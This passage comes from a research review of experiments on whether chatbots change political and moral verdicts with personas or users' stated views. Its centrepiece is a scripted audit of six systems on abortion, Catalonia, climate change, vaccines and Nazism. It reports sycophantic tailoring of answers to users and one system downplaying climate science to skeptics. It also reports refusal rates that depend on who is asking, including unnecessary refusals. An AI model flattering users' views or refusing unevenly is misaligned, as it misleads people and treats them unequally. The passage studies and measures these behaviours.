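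Debevc and colleagues also had the models judge whether 13,320 texts were hate speech against groups such as women, Muslims or Christians. The personas had a modest effect, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability that a model labeled a text as hate speech. But that average combines all ten target groups, so it could stay the same even if a persona made a model more lenient toward attacks on Muslims and stricter about attacks on Christians. The modest effect therefore may not mean that judgments of abuse change less than policy opinions do.

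All of these personas are instructions to take a political position. The longer descriptions spelled out the persona's economic and social principles and pushed the larger models further toward the extremes than short labels did. The shifts toward users in Fu and colleagues' experiment are smaller for most models, but they are better evidence of sycophancy.

### From moral foundations to policy opinions

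Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested the opposite direction, whether changing a model's moral foundations changes its politics. Before giving 12 models the Political Compass Test, they showed each model the six MFQ items for one foundation, with answers that either endorsed or rejected all six, and told it that these answers described its own moral outlook. The table shows the score after endorsing a foundation minus the score after rejecting it, averaged over the models. Negative numbers mean a move to the economic left or toward libertarian answers.

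| Foundation | Economic score | Share of scale | Social score | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | -5.76 | 29% | -3.67 | 18% |
| Fairness | -6.52 | 33% | -3.89 | 19% |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | 9% | +5.36 | 27% |
| Authority | +2.90 | 15% | +6.80 | 34% |
| Purity | +0.61 | 3% | +4.83 | 24% |

Care and fairness mostly change economic opinions, and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) mostly change social ones. Care and fairness have at least as much influence as the binding foundations, so irrelevance to politics can't explain why they stay steady under personas. But the models agreed less on the direction of the change for care than for authority, scoring 0.57 for care and 0.87 for authority on a measure that is 1 when all models move in the same direction.

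In Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' study, models rated care and fairness almost the same whether they played liberals or conservatives. If models derived their economic opinions from those values, the two roles should also produce similar economic opinions, but the results above show that political cues move economic opinions a long way. Models probably take many policy positions directly from the political label, without changing how they rate care. This comparison is indirect because it combines different models and prompts, and no experiment here measured both value ratings and policy opinions under the same cue.

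The figures in the table measure the distance between a model's positions under two opposite instructions, so the shift from its baseline would be smaller. Most of the models started on the economic left and the libertarian side, so rejecting care probably moved them further than endorsing it did. The method is also partly circular. For example, a model that has just agreed with the fairness item on inherited wealth has nearly stated a position on economic policy.

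The size of the shift also depended on whose morals the prompt described. Authority's effect on the social score was 6.80 points when the model adopted the moral views itself and 7.53 points when it predicted the answers of another person who held them. When the model played a political strategist trying to attract such a voter, the effect was 9.28 points, or 46 percent of the scale. Models apparently treat a voter's morals as a stronger guide to politics than morals they adopt themselves, but Yuan and colleagues warn that the strategist role may exaggerate the connection.

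The comparison between models and people covered only two broader theories, utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall benefit, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. The human data came from two groups of 30, selected from 100 participants. One group mostly accepted utilitarian choices and the other mostly rejected them. The group that accepted them was 0.77 points further right on economics and 1.86 points more authoritarian. Models told to endorse or reject utilitarianism differed by 2.35 points on economics and 1.95 on social questions, so their social difference was close to the human one, but their economic difference was about three times as large. Groups of 30 are too small for a precise ratio, and the participants, unlike the models, had not been told to take an extreme position.

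## Contested and settled questions in one experiment

Fu and colleagues tested only policy dilemmas, so their results can't show whether a model that adapts some answers to the user keeps others fixed. Timoneda asked six AI systems both contested and settled questions, using the same conversation script and 0-to-10 scale for each. On abortion, a contested question, most systems changed their answers with the user's views or answered some users more often than others. On climate change and Nazism, which are settled questions, five of the six gave nearly the same verdict to everyone they answered. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4.3, condemned Nazism to every user but played down climate change to skeptics.

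### Seven scripted messages and a question

The design follows correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers job applications that are identical except for a detail such as the applicant's name. Here, the scripted users differ only in the views they reveal. Timoneda registered the systems, topics, scripts and main analyses on July 2, 2026, before collecting the data. Before the main analysis, two amendments corrected the choice of Mistral model and raised the number of conversations per combination from 3 to 50.

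Three of the systems are closed: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The other three are open-weight: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Topic | Kind | Types of user | A score of 10 means | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Contested | 5, strongly conservative to strongly liberal | Legal in all cases | 4 to 6 |
| Catalan independence | Contested | 5, strongly unionist to strongly pro-independence | Full support for independence | 4 to 6 |
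| Climate change | Settled | 5, strongly skeptical to strongly accepting | Human-caused and a serious threat | 10 |
| Nazism | Settled | 2, sympathetic and neutral | Unambiguous condemnation | 10 |
| Pineapple on pizza | Trivial | 3, against, indifferent and in favor | It absolutely belongs | None |

Each topic also has a baseline, in which the user asks the question without revealing anything first. That makes 25 types of conversation, and 50 of each for six systems gives 7,500. The others run as follows:

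1. The user sends seven messages: a greeting, a reason for raising the topic, three messages with their view, a summary and a thank-you. The system replies to each one.
2. The user asks the test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?"
3. The user presses twice for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer they want.
4. On the four political topics, the user asks the system to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10.
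5. In the abortion conversations, the user then asks about access to guns and presses twice more.

The strongly conservative user says that life starts at conception and concludes that abortion should be illegal without exceptions. This cue is an opinion on the question that follows, and Fu and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to such opinions than to group labels such as "Republican". Timoneda replies that the systems also inferred a general political identity, because they placed more liberal scripted users higher on the political scale. But many conversations produced no number, and GPT gave one in only 4 of 250 climate conversations.

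Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models short user biographies and questions on ten contentious topics. A stated liberal or conservative ideology moved every model with enough data toward the user, and had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. Wording changes in the questions, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", reversed the side that open-weight models took in 16.9 percent of matched pairs. Labels therefore move answers on contested questions too, but Timoneda's results don't show what a bare label does to answers on climate change.

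### Refusals and the average that hides them

Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers and then scored those that took a position. An answer counts as a position only if the system presents it as its own view or as plain fact. "I think both sides have real merit" is a position with a score of 5, while a neutral list of both sides' arguments is a refusal. Timoneda reports refusals separately and leaves them out of the stance averages.

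The following invented example shows why. Three systems answer a conservative, an undecided and a liberal user about abortion.

| | Follows every user | Refuses everyone | Gives everyone a balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative user | 1 | refusal | 5 |
| Undecided user | 5 | refusal | 5 |
| Liberal user | 9 | refusal | 5 |
| Average, with refusals counted as 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of users who get a position | 100% | 0% | 100% |
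| Change in score per step | 4 | none | 0 |

An audit that reported only the average would classify all three systems as centrist. Audits with anonymous users have a similar limitation. In a Washington Post test summarized in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 40 percent of Grok 4.3's contained only left-leaning arguments. Those figures don't measure what either system would tell a user whose politics it knew.

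To measure how far answers follow the user, Timoneda fits a line to the answers that took a position:

stance = a + b × user's view + c × number of presses

The user's view runs from -2 to +2 on the topics with five types of user and from -1 to +1 on pizza. The slope b is the number of points an answer moves toward the user's view for each one-point change in that view. If b is 0.79 on abortion, the fitted answers to the two most extreme users differ by 4 × 0.79, or about 3.2 points.

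The two judges gave the same label to 94 percent of the answers, and Timoneda dropped the rest from the stance analysis. Both judges are also among the models tested, but the main results hold with either judge alone. The check against a human coder is more limited, because it used 700 pilot answers on abortion from an earlier GPT release, and the judges scored only 145 of these for stance. Their scores on those 145 correlated with the human's at 0.74.

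### Every system adapts on pizza

On the first question about pizza, the slopes were 1.72 for Mistral, 1.88 for Claude, 2.56 for GPT, 3.37 for DeepSeek, 3.78 for Gemma and 4.34 for Grok. One step on this topic covers half the range of users, so answers to pineapple lovers and haters were about 3.4 points apart for Mistral and 8.7 for Grok. Gemma never took a position on abortion, but its pizza result shows that it can adapt to users. Timoneda concludes that restraint on political questions is a policy, not an inability to adapt.

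GPT's average answer rose from 6.5 at the first question to well above 9 after the second press, when it told almost everyone that pineapple belongs on pizza. Across all three answers, its slope is only 1.22, which puts the two extremes 2.4 points apart. GPT adapted less on pizza than on abortion, so models don't always adapt most when the stakes are low.

### Abortion: who gets an answer and what it says

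The table shows how often each system took a position for users at the two extremes, and the slope over all answers that took a position.

| System | Strongly conservative users answered | Strongly liberal users answered | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 24% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 26% | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 31% | 0.43 |
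| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | none |

GPT's answers shifted toward each type of user's views from a liberal baseline of 6.79. Its averages ranged from 8.40 for strong liberals to 4.82 for strong conservatives. It told liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and on average it offered conservatives a compromise.

DeepSeek refused about three quarters of the questions. When it answered, its answers to strong conservatives favored an almost total ban (0.09), while its answers to everyone else were liberal. Mistral's slope is also positive, but its answers to strong conservatives still averaged 6.65, so they shifted toward the conservative position without reaching it.

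Grok accommodated only conservatives. Its answers averaged 0.07 for strong conservatives. For strong liberals they averaged about 4, which is slightly on the restrictive side. It also argued with strong liberals before the question came up.

Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users but refused 97 percent of everyone else's questions. Some of the 48 answers favored legal abortion and others favored restrictions, so Claude did not simply agree with these users. The script may partly explain the difference, because a user who rejects all exceptions invites a correction about medical emergencies, and the strongly liberal script contains nothing as easy to correct. All 50 of Claude's replies to strongly conservative users' summaries argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy, which supports this explanation. The judges gave these replies an average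 score of 2.97 because the rubric counts "illegal with exceptions" as restrictive even when it contradicts the user.

Claude's slope is hard to interpret because Claude refused liberals more often than conservatives, and the few liberals who got an answer may be unusual. Timoneda therefore uses a method by the economist David Lee, which assumes that any conversation in which a liberal got an answer would also have produced one if the user had been conservative. Claude answered 35 percent of the strong conservatives' questions and 5 percent of the strong liberals', so only about one in seven of the conservative answers has a liberal counterpart. Nobody knows which ones, so the method compares the liberal answers with the highest-scoring seventh of the conservative answers and then with the lowest-scoring seventh.

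For Claude, the resulting gap between liberals and conservatives is between -0.43 and 4.57 points, so there may be no gap. The gap is at least 7.8 points for DeepSeek, 3.3 for Grok and 1.2 for Mistral. The results therefore reliably show a difference in whom Claude answers, but not in what it tells them.

Refusing can also come too late to keep a system neutral. DeepSeek's replies to the user's summary, one turn before the thank-you, averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems had already taken the user's side when they declined most of the direct questions. Timoneda did not preregister this analysis.

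Earlier studies also found that refusals depend on who is asking or which role the model plays. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* (2026) describes MIT research on three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. One of them refused far more often when a biography described the user as less educated or foreign. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested assigned personas and found that unnecessary refusals were more common for Black, White, transgender and Muslim personas, among others, but that the choice of model mattered much more than the persona.

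### Catalan independence

The same system can treat two contested questions differently. DeepSeek refused 76 percent of the abortion questions but only 35 percent of those on Catalan independence. Its answers on independence averaged 1.74 for strong unionists and 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. The slope, 2.25, is the largest on either contested topic, and it stays positive even if every refused answer is given the value that would weaken the result most.

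GPT followed users here too, from 2.80 to 6.95, with a slope of 1.16. Mistral's slope was 1.25, but it refused three quarters of the questions. Claude refused 96 percent, with no difference between types of user. It gave only ten answers, too few for a meaningful slope. Gemma again took no position.

On Catalonia, Grok answered 56 percent of the questions from strong unionists but only 5 percent of those from strong supporters of independence. Its average answer to every type of user was unionist, so users differed mainly in how often they got an answer. On abortion, its answers changed with the user, but its refusal rate depended little on the user's politics.

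Pressure produced many of these positions. DeepSeek took such a position in 19 percent of its first answers and in at least 95 percent of its answers each time it was pressed. An audit that stopped after one question would have missed most of its accommodation.

### Climate change, vaccines and Nazism

The table shows the average climate answers to the two extreme types of user, and the slopes for climate change and vaccine safety. Timoneda added vaccine safety as a second scientific topic after the main run, as planned in the registration.

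| System | Climate, strong skeptic | Climate, strong accepter | Climate slope | Vaccine slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.47 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Grok answered every climate question, and its baseline of 9.64 was close to the scientific consensus. In most of its answers to skeptics, it accepted that humans cause climate change but played down its seriousness. In 22 to 31 percent, depending on the type of skeptic, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Pressing Grok moved it back toward the consensus by 0.85 points each time. Even users who strongly accepted climate change got answers below the baseline, so part of the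 drop probably comes from the conversation itself rather than the user's skepticism.

Gemma is a less obvious exception. It kept the same stance on climate change when it took one, but it did so in only 52 and 58 percent of its answers to the two types of skeptic, compared with at least 96 percent for everyone else. Five systems therefore kept the same verdict for everyone, but only four gave it equally often to everyone.

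The results on vaccine safety, where GPT-5.5 was the only judge, were similar but weaker. Grok's answers averaged 5.21 for strong skeptics and 3.71 for moderate ones, so it agreed more with the moderate skeptics. Gemma refused 47 percent of the questions from strong skeptics, and DeepSeek moved somewhat toward the views of moderate ones. Only GPT, Claude and Mistral kept their answers almost unchanged on both scientific topics.

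Answers on settled questions are already at the top of the scale, so a user who accepts the science can't raise them. This ceiling effect roughly halves how much the answers can vary with the user's views, but it can't explain why they didn't fall for skeptics. GPT's answer on climate change could have fallen almost 10 points, but it fell only 0.02 points below its baseline for strong skeptics. Its answer on abortion had less room to fall, yet it dropped about 2 points for strong conservatives.

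The scale misses smaller adjustments. An answer that calls climate change human-caused and serious scores 9 or 10 whether it praises the skeptic's independent thinking or bluntly contradicts them. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint on ChatGPT and Grok, measured agreement, validation and confidence in facts. Its simulated users never stated their ideology, yet the chatbots adapted to it on vaccine safety as well as on immigration and election integrity. This conflicts with GPT's flat scores on vaccines unless ChatGPT changes its tone and confidence more than its verdict, or its behavior changed between releases.

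Timoneda's users also follow a fixed script and never argue with a reply. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who argued one side over five turns, on 38 mostly political, economic and scientific topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Across 13 assistants, the median sycophancy rate was 50 percent when users asked for the assistant's opinion and 79 percent when they debated without asking. A system that holds firm when a skeptic only states a view could therefore change its answer when the skeptic debates.

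*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) supports the contrast between trivial and scientific questions with a different method, measuring how often a model agrees with users on each side of a topic. On cats and dogs, agreement was 100 percent for one side and 95 percent for the other, while on climate change it was 5.6 and 95 percent. But agreement also differed sharply between sides on vegetarianism (85 and 0 percent) and remote work (100 and 10 percent), so models can keep their position on matters of opinion too.

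No system refused to answer about Nazism when the user had revealed a view. The sympathetic user says that history judges the Nazis too harshly and that people ignore what they got right. Every system still called Nazism evil, and no system's average scores for the two types of user differed by more than 0.27 points.

This result depends on a correction. When asked for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most systems replied only "Yes". The judges saw each answer without the question and often scored it 5 or 0. The judging instructions thus made the systems appear to soften, with averages after the second press of 5.26 for Gemma and 7.30 for Grok. Timoneda rescored the "Yes" replies as 10, which is clearly what they meant.

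The test is fairly easy for a model. Timoneda deliberately kept the script mild, and few texts in a model's training data would contradict the verdict. The test also includes only two types of user, so it can't show whether a more committed sympathizer would get a different answer.

### A question about guns

The abortion conversations end with a question about whether people should have free access to guns, a topic the user had not mentioned before. A system that had learned only the user's view on abortion should give everyone the same answer. If it had inferred that the user was conservative or liberal, that could also affect its answer about guns.

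Only Grok's answers on abortion varied with the user's view, with a slope of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (near-total restriction). Its answers averaged 3.08 for strong opponents of abortion and between 4.5 and 5.3 for all other groups of users. Grok replied with just "Yes" to free access in 35 percent of its answers to strong opponents, in 6 or 7 percent of those to moderate opponents, undecided users and anonymous users, and in none of those to supporters of legal abortion. Grok refused 63 percent of the gun questions, and Gemma refused all of them.

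The size of the slope depends on which model judges the answers. GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as 0 and a bare "No" almost always as 6, while Claude scored both as 5. The slope is 0.43 with GPT-5.5's scores alone and 0.11 with Claude's alone, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Counting the bare answers avoids this disagreement, and the pattern remains, but the 35 percent comes from only 16 answers, and one conversation can contribute up to three.

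The order of the questions also makes carry-over more likely. Just before the gun question, the user asks the system to rate their politics, and Grok gave a number in 248 of the 250 abortion conversations. It typically placed strong opponents of abortion at the conservative end of the scale. The result shows that an identity inferred from one topic can affect answers on another, but not how often this happens when nobody asks about the user's politics.

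### Two releases of Grok

Timoneda had run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and kept the conversations, so the two releases can be compared. GPT-5.5 was the only scorer for both sets. The table combines the first answer with the answers to the two presses, for a total of 150 answers per type of user.

| User | Grok 3: answered | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: answered | Grok 4.3: average |
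|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 expressed almost unconditional support for legal abortion to strong liberals and support for a near ban to moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 gave strong liberals a middling answer but still agreed with strong conservatives, and it answered them much more often. If refusals count as 5, the average answer moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that compared only averages would have found little change.

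The February conversations were not part of the preregistered study, and they include no baseline. Some scores rest on very few answers, such as Grok 3's score for strong conservatives, which comes from two. The change for strong liberals is better supported, with 34 and 44 answers. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can query Grok 3 for more data anymore.

xAI had changed Grok's politics before. The Decoder reports a New York Times analysis which found that updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions by July 2025. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left at that point. The two analyses used different questions and methods, so they don't form a single trend, but both show that results for one release may not apply to the next.

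### From scripts to real accounts

Timoneda's study is an English-language preprint by a single researcher, and no other group has repeated it. Timoneda tested the closed systems through their developer interfaces (APIs), which can behave differently from the consumer apps. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which two newer models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Through the API, Grok named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97 percent. The consumer versions declined the same request.

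CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test by Princeton researchers in which 160 users of the ChatGPT app in five states asked election questions from their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms, with the app's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers shifted 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party, less than 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT gave an outright voting recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

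In Timoneda's experiment, GPT's abortion answers to strong liberals and strong conservatives differed by 3.6 points out of 10. Those users had just stated their views on abortion over several messages, while ChatGPT's memory may have contained little about the Princeton participants' politics. The Princeton figure also compares memory on with memory off for ordinary partisans, rather than strong liberals with strong conservatives. Both figures could be accurate if answers shift a lot for users who state their opinions and only a little for those who don't.

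A week after the election, the researchers repeated the test with 167 users. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), answers shifted toward the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When users asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT now named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, and memory made no substantial difference to how often it did so.

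## Judgments about specific harmful acts

When models play a persona and judge a dilemma in which every option harms someone, their verdicts shift with the persona, and political personas shift them the most. Researchers have done much less work on acts that nearly everyone condemns. In the few experiments on such acts, verdicts hardly changed, but the personas had no reason to approve of the acts.

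### From stated values to verdicts

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' questionnaire scores match their verdicts on concrete acts. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since superseded, filled in the MFQ and rated 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). Each model did this 200 times, half the time with the questionnaire first. The descriptions come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Kirgis also used, and each shows a violation of a single foundation. In a care vignette, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in a fairness vignette, a student copies a classmate's exam answers.

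The researchers then tested how well the five questionnaire scores predicted the ratings of the vignettes. In people, the scores explained 17 to 38 percent of the differences in ratings, depending on the foundation. In the two models, they mostly explained less than 8 percent, and less than 1 percent for GPT-4's ratings of physical harm. The care score did not reliably predict the care ratings in either model, but Claude's purity score predicted its ratings for every type of vignette, including physical harm. Nunes and colleagues call this mismatch between scores and ratings hypocrisy.

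The low percentages are not strong evidence of a contradiction between a model's values and its verdicts. People's scores differ because people hold different values, but repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance. Suppose a model rated every care item 5 and condemned every cruel act with a 5 in all 200 runs. Its values and verdicts would be consistent, but the care score would predict nothing because the verdicts would never vary. The low percentages show that chance variation in the questionnaire doesn't carry over to the vignettes, not that a model rates compassion highly and then excuses cruelty.

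A better test would have a model play many different people and check whether the personas with low care scores also condemn cruelty less. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have repeated the original comparison on models from 2025 or 2026.

The study does give a reason to prefer vignettes, since Claude 2.1 answered them more consistently than the questionnaire. On a measure that is 1 when all items for a foundation get matching ratings, it scored 0.46 on the questionnaire and 0.91 on the vignettes. People scored 0.74 and 0.87.

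### How firmly models put physical harm first

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, with no persona assigned, choose the worse of two vignettes. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The vignettes covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, emotional harm, disloyalty and disrespect for authority, at six levels of severity. At each level, each model compared every kind of wrong with every other, in both orders.

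These choices form a ranking only if they don't go in a circle. A model that judges physical harm worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, must also judge physical harm worse than disrespect. The models met this condition in 36 of the 60 sets of choices. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of those 36 rankings, as the stable-core hypothesis predicts.

But in 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two vignettes changed the ranking or whether there was one. Physical harm never came last with the vignettes in their original order, but it came last in four rankings after the swap. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from first to sixth out of seven.

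When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. Averaging can produce a preference from unstable answers. If a model picks the physical harm as worse with 90 percent probability in one order and 30 percent in the other, the average is 60 percent, which counts as a preference. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings the model gave in a single set.

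Human raters found the physical harms in the vignettes more severe than the disloyal acts at every level, so a judge who cared only about severity would tend to rank physical harm first. The models also had to answer immediately with a single number, and models that reason first might answer more consistently. Still, if the order of two sentences can move physical harm down the list, an order effect can look like a persona effect in an experiment that shows each dilemma in only one order.

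### Ordinary wrongs and contested acts under the same persona

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, come closest to testing clear wrongs and contested acts under the same identity cue. They told models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from the model's internal activations whether it represents an action as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than asking it for a verdict.

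The researchers trained three types of probe on the model without a persona, using pairs of first-person statements about uncontroversial acts. In one pair, the first statement comes from an employee who truthfully tells a supervisor that they are too sick to work, and the second from an employee who lies about being sick to skip the shift. On 400 held-out statements, the probes were about 99 percent accurate at separating acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. Their accuracy stayed high when the model played either persona.

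The same probes then read 300 statements about contested acts on 30 topics, such as abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. For acts that conservatives typically endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative persona, depending on the probe. So a single sentence about politics reversed the probes' readings for contested acts but barely changed them for ordinary wrongs.

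The stable-core hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that the model has such a core. Liberals and conservatives both disapprove of lying to an employer, so a model that portrayed them accurately would give the same verdict in both roles. Accuracy measures only whether a statement is classified correctly as acceptable or unacceptable, so a reading could drop from 99 to 60 percent "unacceptable" without counting as an error. An internal reading may also differ from what the model would tell a user.

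Direct evidence on serious cruelty is thinner still. Lee and colleagues' personas agreed that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person could do, but that statement is general and doesn't describe a specific case. Timoneda's sympathetic user got the same condemnation of Nazism as the neutral one, but that was a judgment of a regime rather than a particular act. Neither experiment, nor the one by Kozlowski and colleagues, paired a description of a brutal act with a persona or user who approves of it. That pairing is needed to test whether a model's core values stay stable when an identity cue pushes against them.

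### Dilemmas that trade one harm for another

Researchers have studied dilemmas more, where people who agree that killing is wrong may still disagree about whom to save. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of participants chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Each model answered without a persona and with each of 14 personas, which formed seven opposing pairs such as old and young or conservative and progressive.

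The researchers measured nine preferences, such as sparing more people over fewer, humans over pets, and people of high social status over people of low status. Each preference runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means that the attribute makes no difference. To compare two personas, they took the distance between their preferences:

distance = √(sum over the nine preferences of (first persona's value − second persona's value)²)

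For GPT-4o, the distance between the conservative and progressive personas was 0.48, far larger than for its other pairs. A distance of 0.48 could mean a difference of 0.16 on each of the nine preferences, or of 0.48 on only one. Much of the distance came from social status. The conservative persona favored people of higher status and the progressive persona favored people of lower status, which reversed the model's default preference.

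Real conservatives and progressives gave similar answers in the Moral Machine. The largest group differences were by age and gender, and no group reversed any of the nine preferences. GPT-4o's personas therefore showed a political divide over whom to save that hardly exists among the participants, much as role-playing models exaggerate the gap between partisans on authority. The progressive persona did not become indifferent to killing. Every option in these dilemmas kills someone, so the experiment can show that a persona changes whose lives the model favors, but not whether the persona would approve of needless harm.

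Results are similar for everyday conflicts. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 relationship disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It included only disputes on which human judges had split evenly, so the human average is 3 on a scale from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B scored each dispute on this scale while playing 500 personas who varied in age, gender, country, social class, political views and personality.

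In GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, every group of personas on average blamed the author more than the other people in the dispute. Political views and personality had the largest effects. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the author most and libertarian left-wing ones least, while social class made no reliable difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that personas change the degree of blame rather than its direction. That is true of the averages over 131 disputes, but in individual disputes the personas often disagreed about who was at fault. The researchers used pairs of personas that disagreed for the debates in the second half of their study.

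The models' verdicts changed direction when the prompt made the models a party to the dispute. The table shows average scores over 100 of the personas.

| Viewpoint | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The author of the post | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The author's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

The two sides' verdicts are about 1.5 points apart, more than a third of the scale. A model speaking as one party blames the other. The experiment assigned these viewpoints, so it doesn't measure how far a model sides with a user who describes their own quarrel. Reversing the order of the answer options had an effect here too, moving Llama's average from 2.71 (mild blame of the author) to 3.05 (neutral), but GPT-4o's by only 0.13.

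If a model's verdict changes because the facts have changed, that is not evidence against a stable core of values. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured how large such changes are when models are given no persona. They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, for example by killing the leader of a gang to save hostages. Most models preferred to keep the rule. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or changed the strangers to family members.

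Adding a few words about the situation made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were about the same size, from 8 points when the benefits were explicit to 12 points when family was involved. Unlike the people surveyed, models mostly reacted more to benefits than to family. Persona experiments should account for this, because a 10-point shift in a dilemma is within the range that such added words can produce.

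### Refusal as a harm judgment

A refusal can reveal a judgment about harm that a model never states. Kim and colleagues report how often each model clearly chose an option in the Moral Machine dilemmas. In the remaining answers, the model refused or didn't pick a side.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Conservative | 97.4% | 99.8% | 7.2% |
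| Progressive | 92.5% | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| Very religious | 89.9% | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| Not religious | 97.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% |

On the same set of dilemmas, Llama 2 gave a clear answer to 93 percent without a persona and to 6 percent as a very religious person. Every persona in the study lowered that share, including those that only stated an age or an income. The model seems to have reacted more to the description of a person, especially a sensitive description, than to the harm in the dilemma. GPT-4o answered at least 89 percent of the dilemmas under every persona, so not all models react this way.

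These gaps also distort the comparison of verdicts. Llama 2 gave about 720 valid answers with the conservative persona and about 3,620 with the progressive one, and the two sets may cover different kinds of dilemma. Any difference in preferences between them therefore combines changes in the model's verdicts with changes in which questions it answered, as with Claude's abortion answers in Timoneda's experiment.

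These figures are for assigned personas, but refusal rates also varied with the user's identity in the MIT research and in Timoneda's abortion conversations. A refusal therefore isn't a clean measure of how harmful a model considers a request. Measuring that would require sending requests that range in harmfulness, each under several stated user identities.

### Pressure from views without an identity

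Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested whether models give up a moral judgment when others disagree. They are only indirect evidence about the stable core, because their prompts don't include anyone's politics, religion or background. A model could resist a stranger's argument and still adapt to a user who mentions being devout, or the other way around.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 dilemmas with no agreed answer, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models rated each on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented an argument for a different rating and measured how far each model moved toward it. Models moved 30 to 50 percent of the way when the new rating was 1 or 2 points from the model's own, and 7 to 24 percent when it was 4 or more points away.

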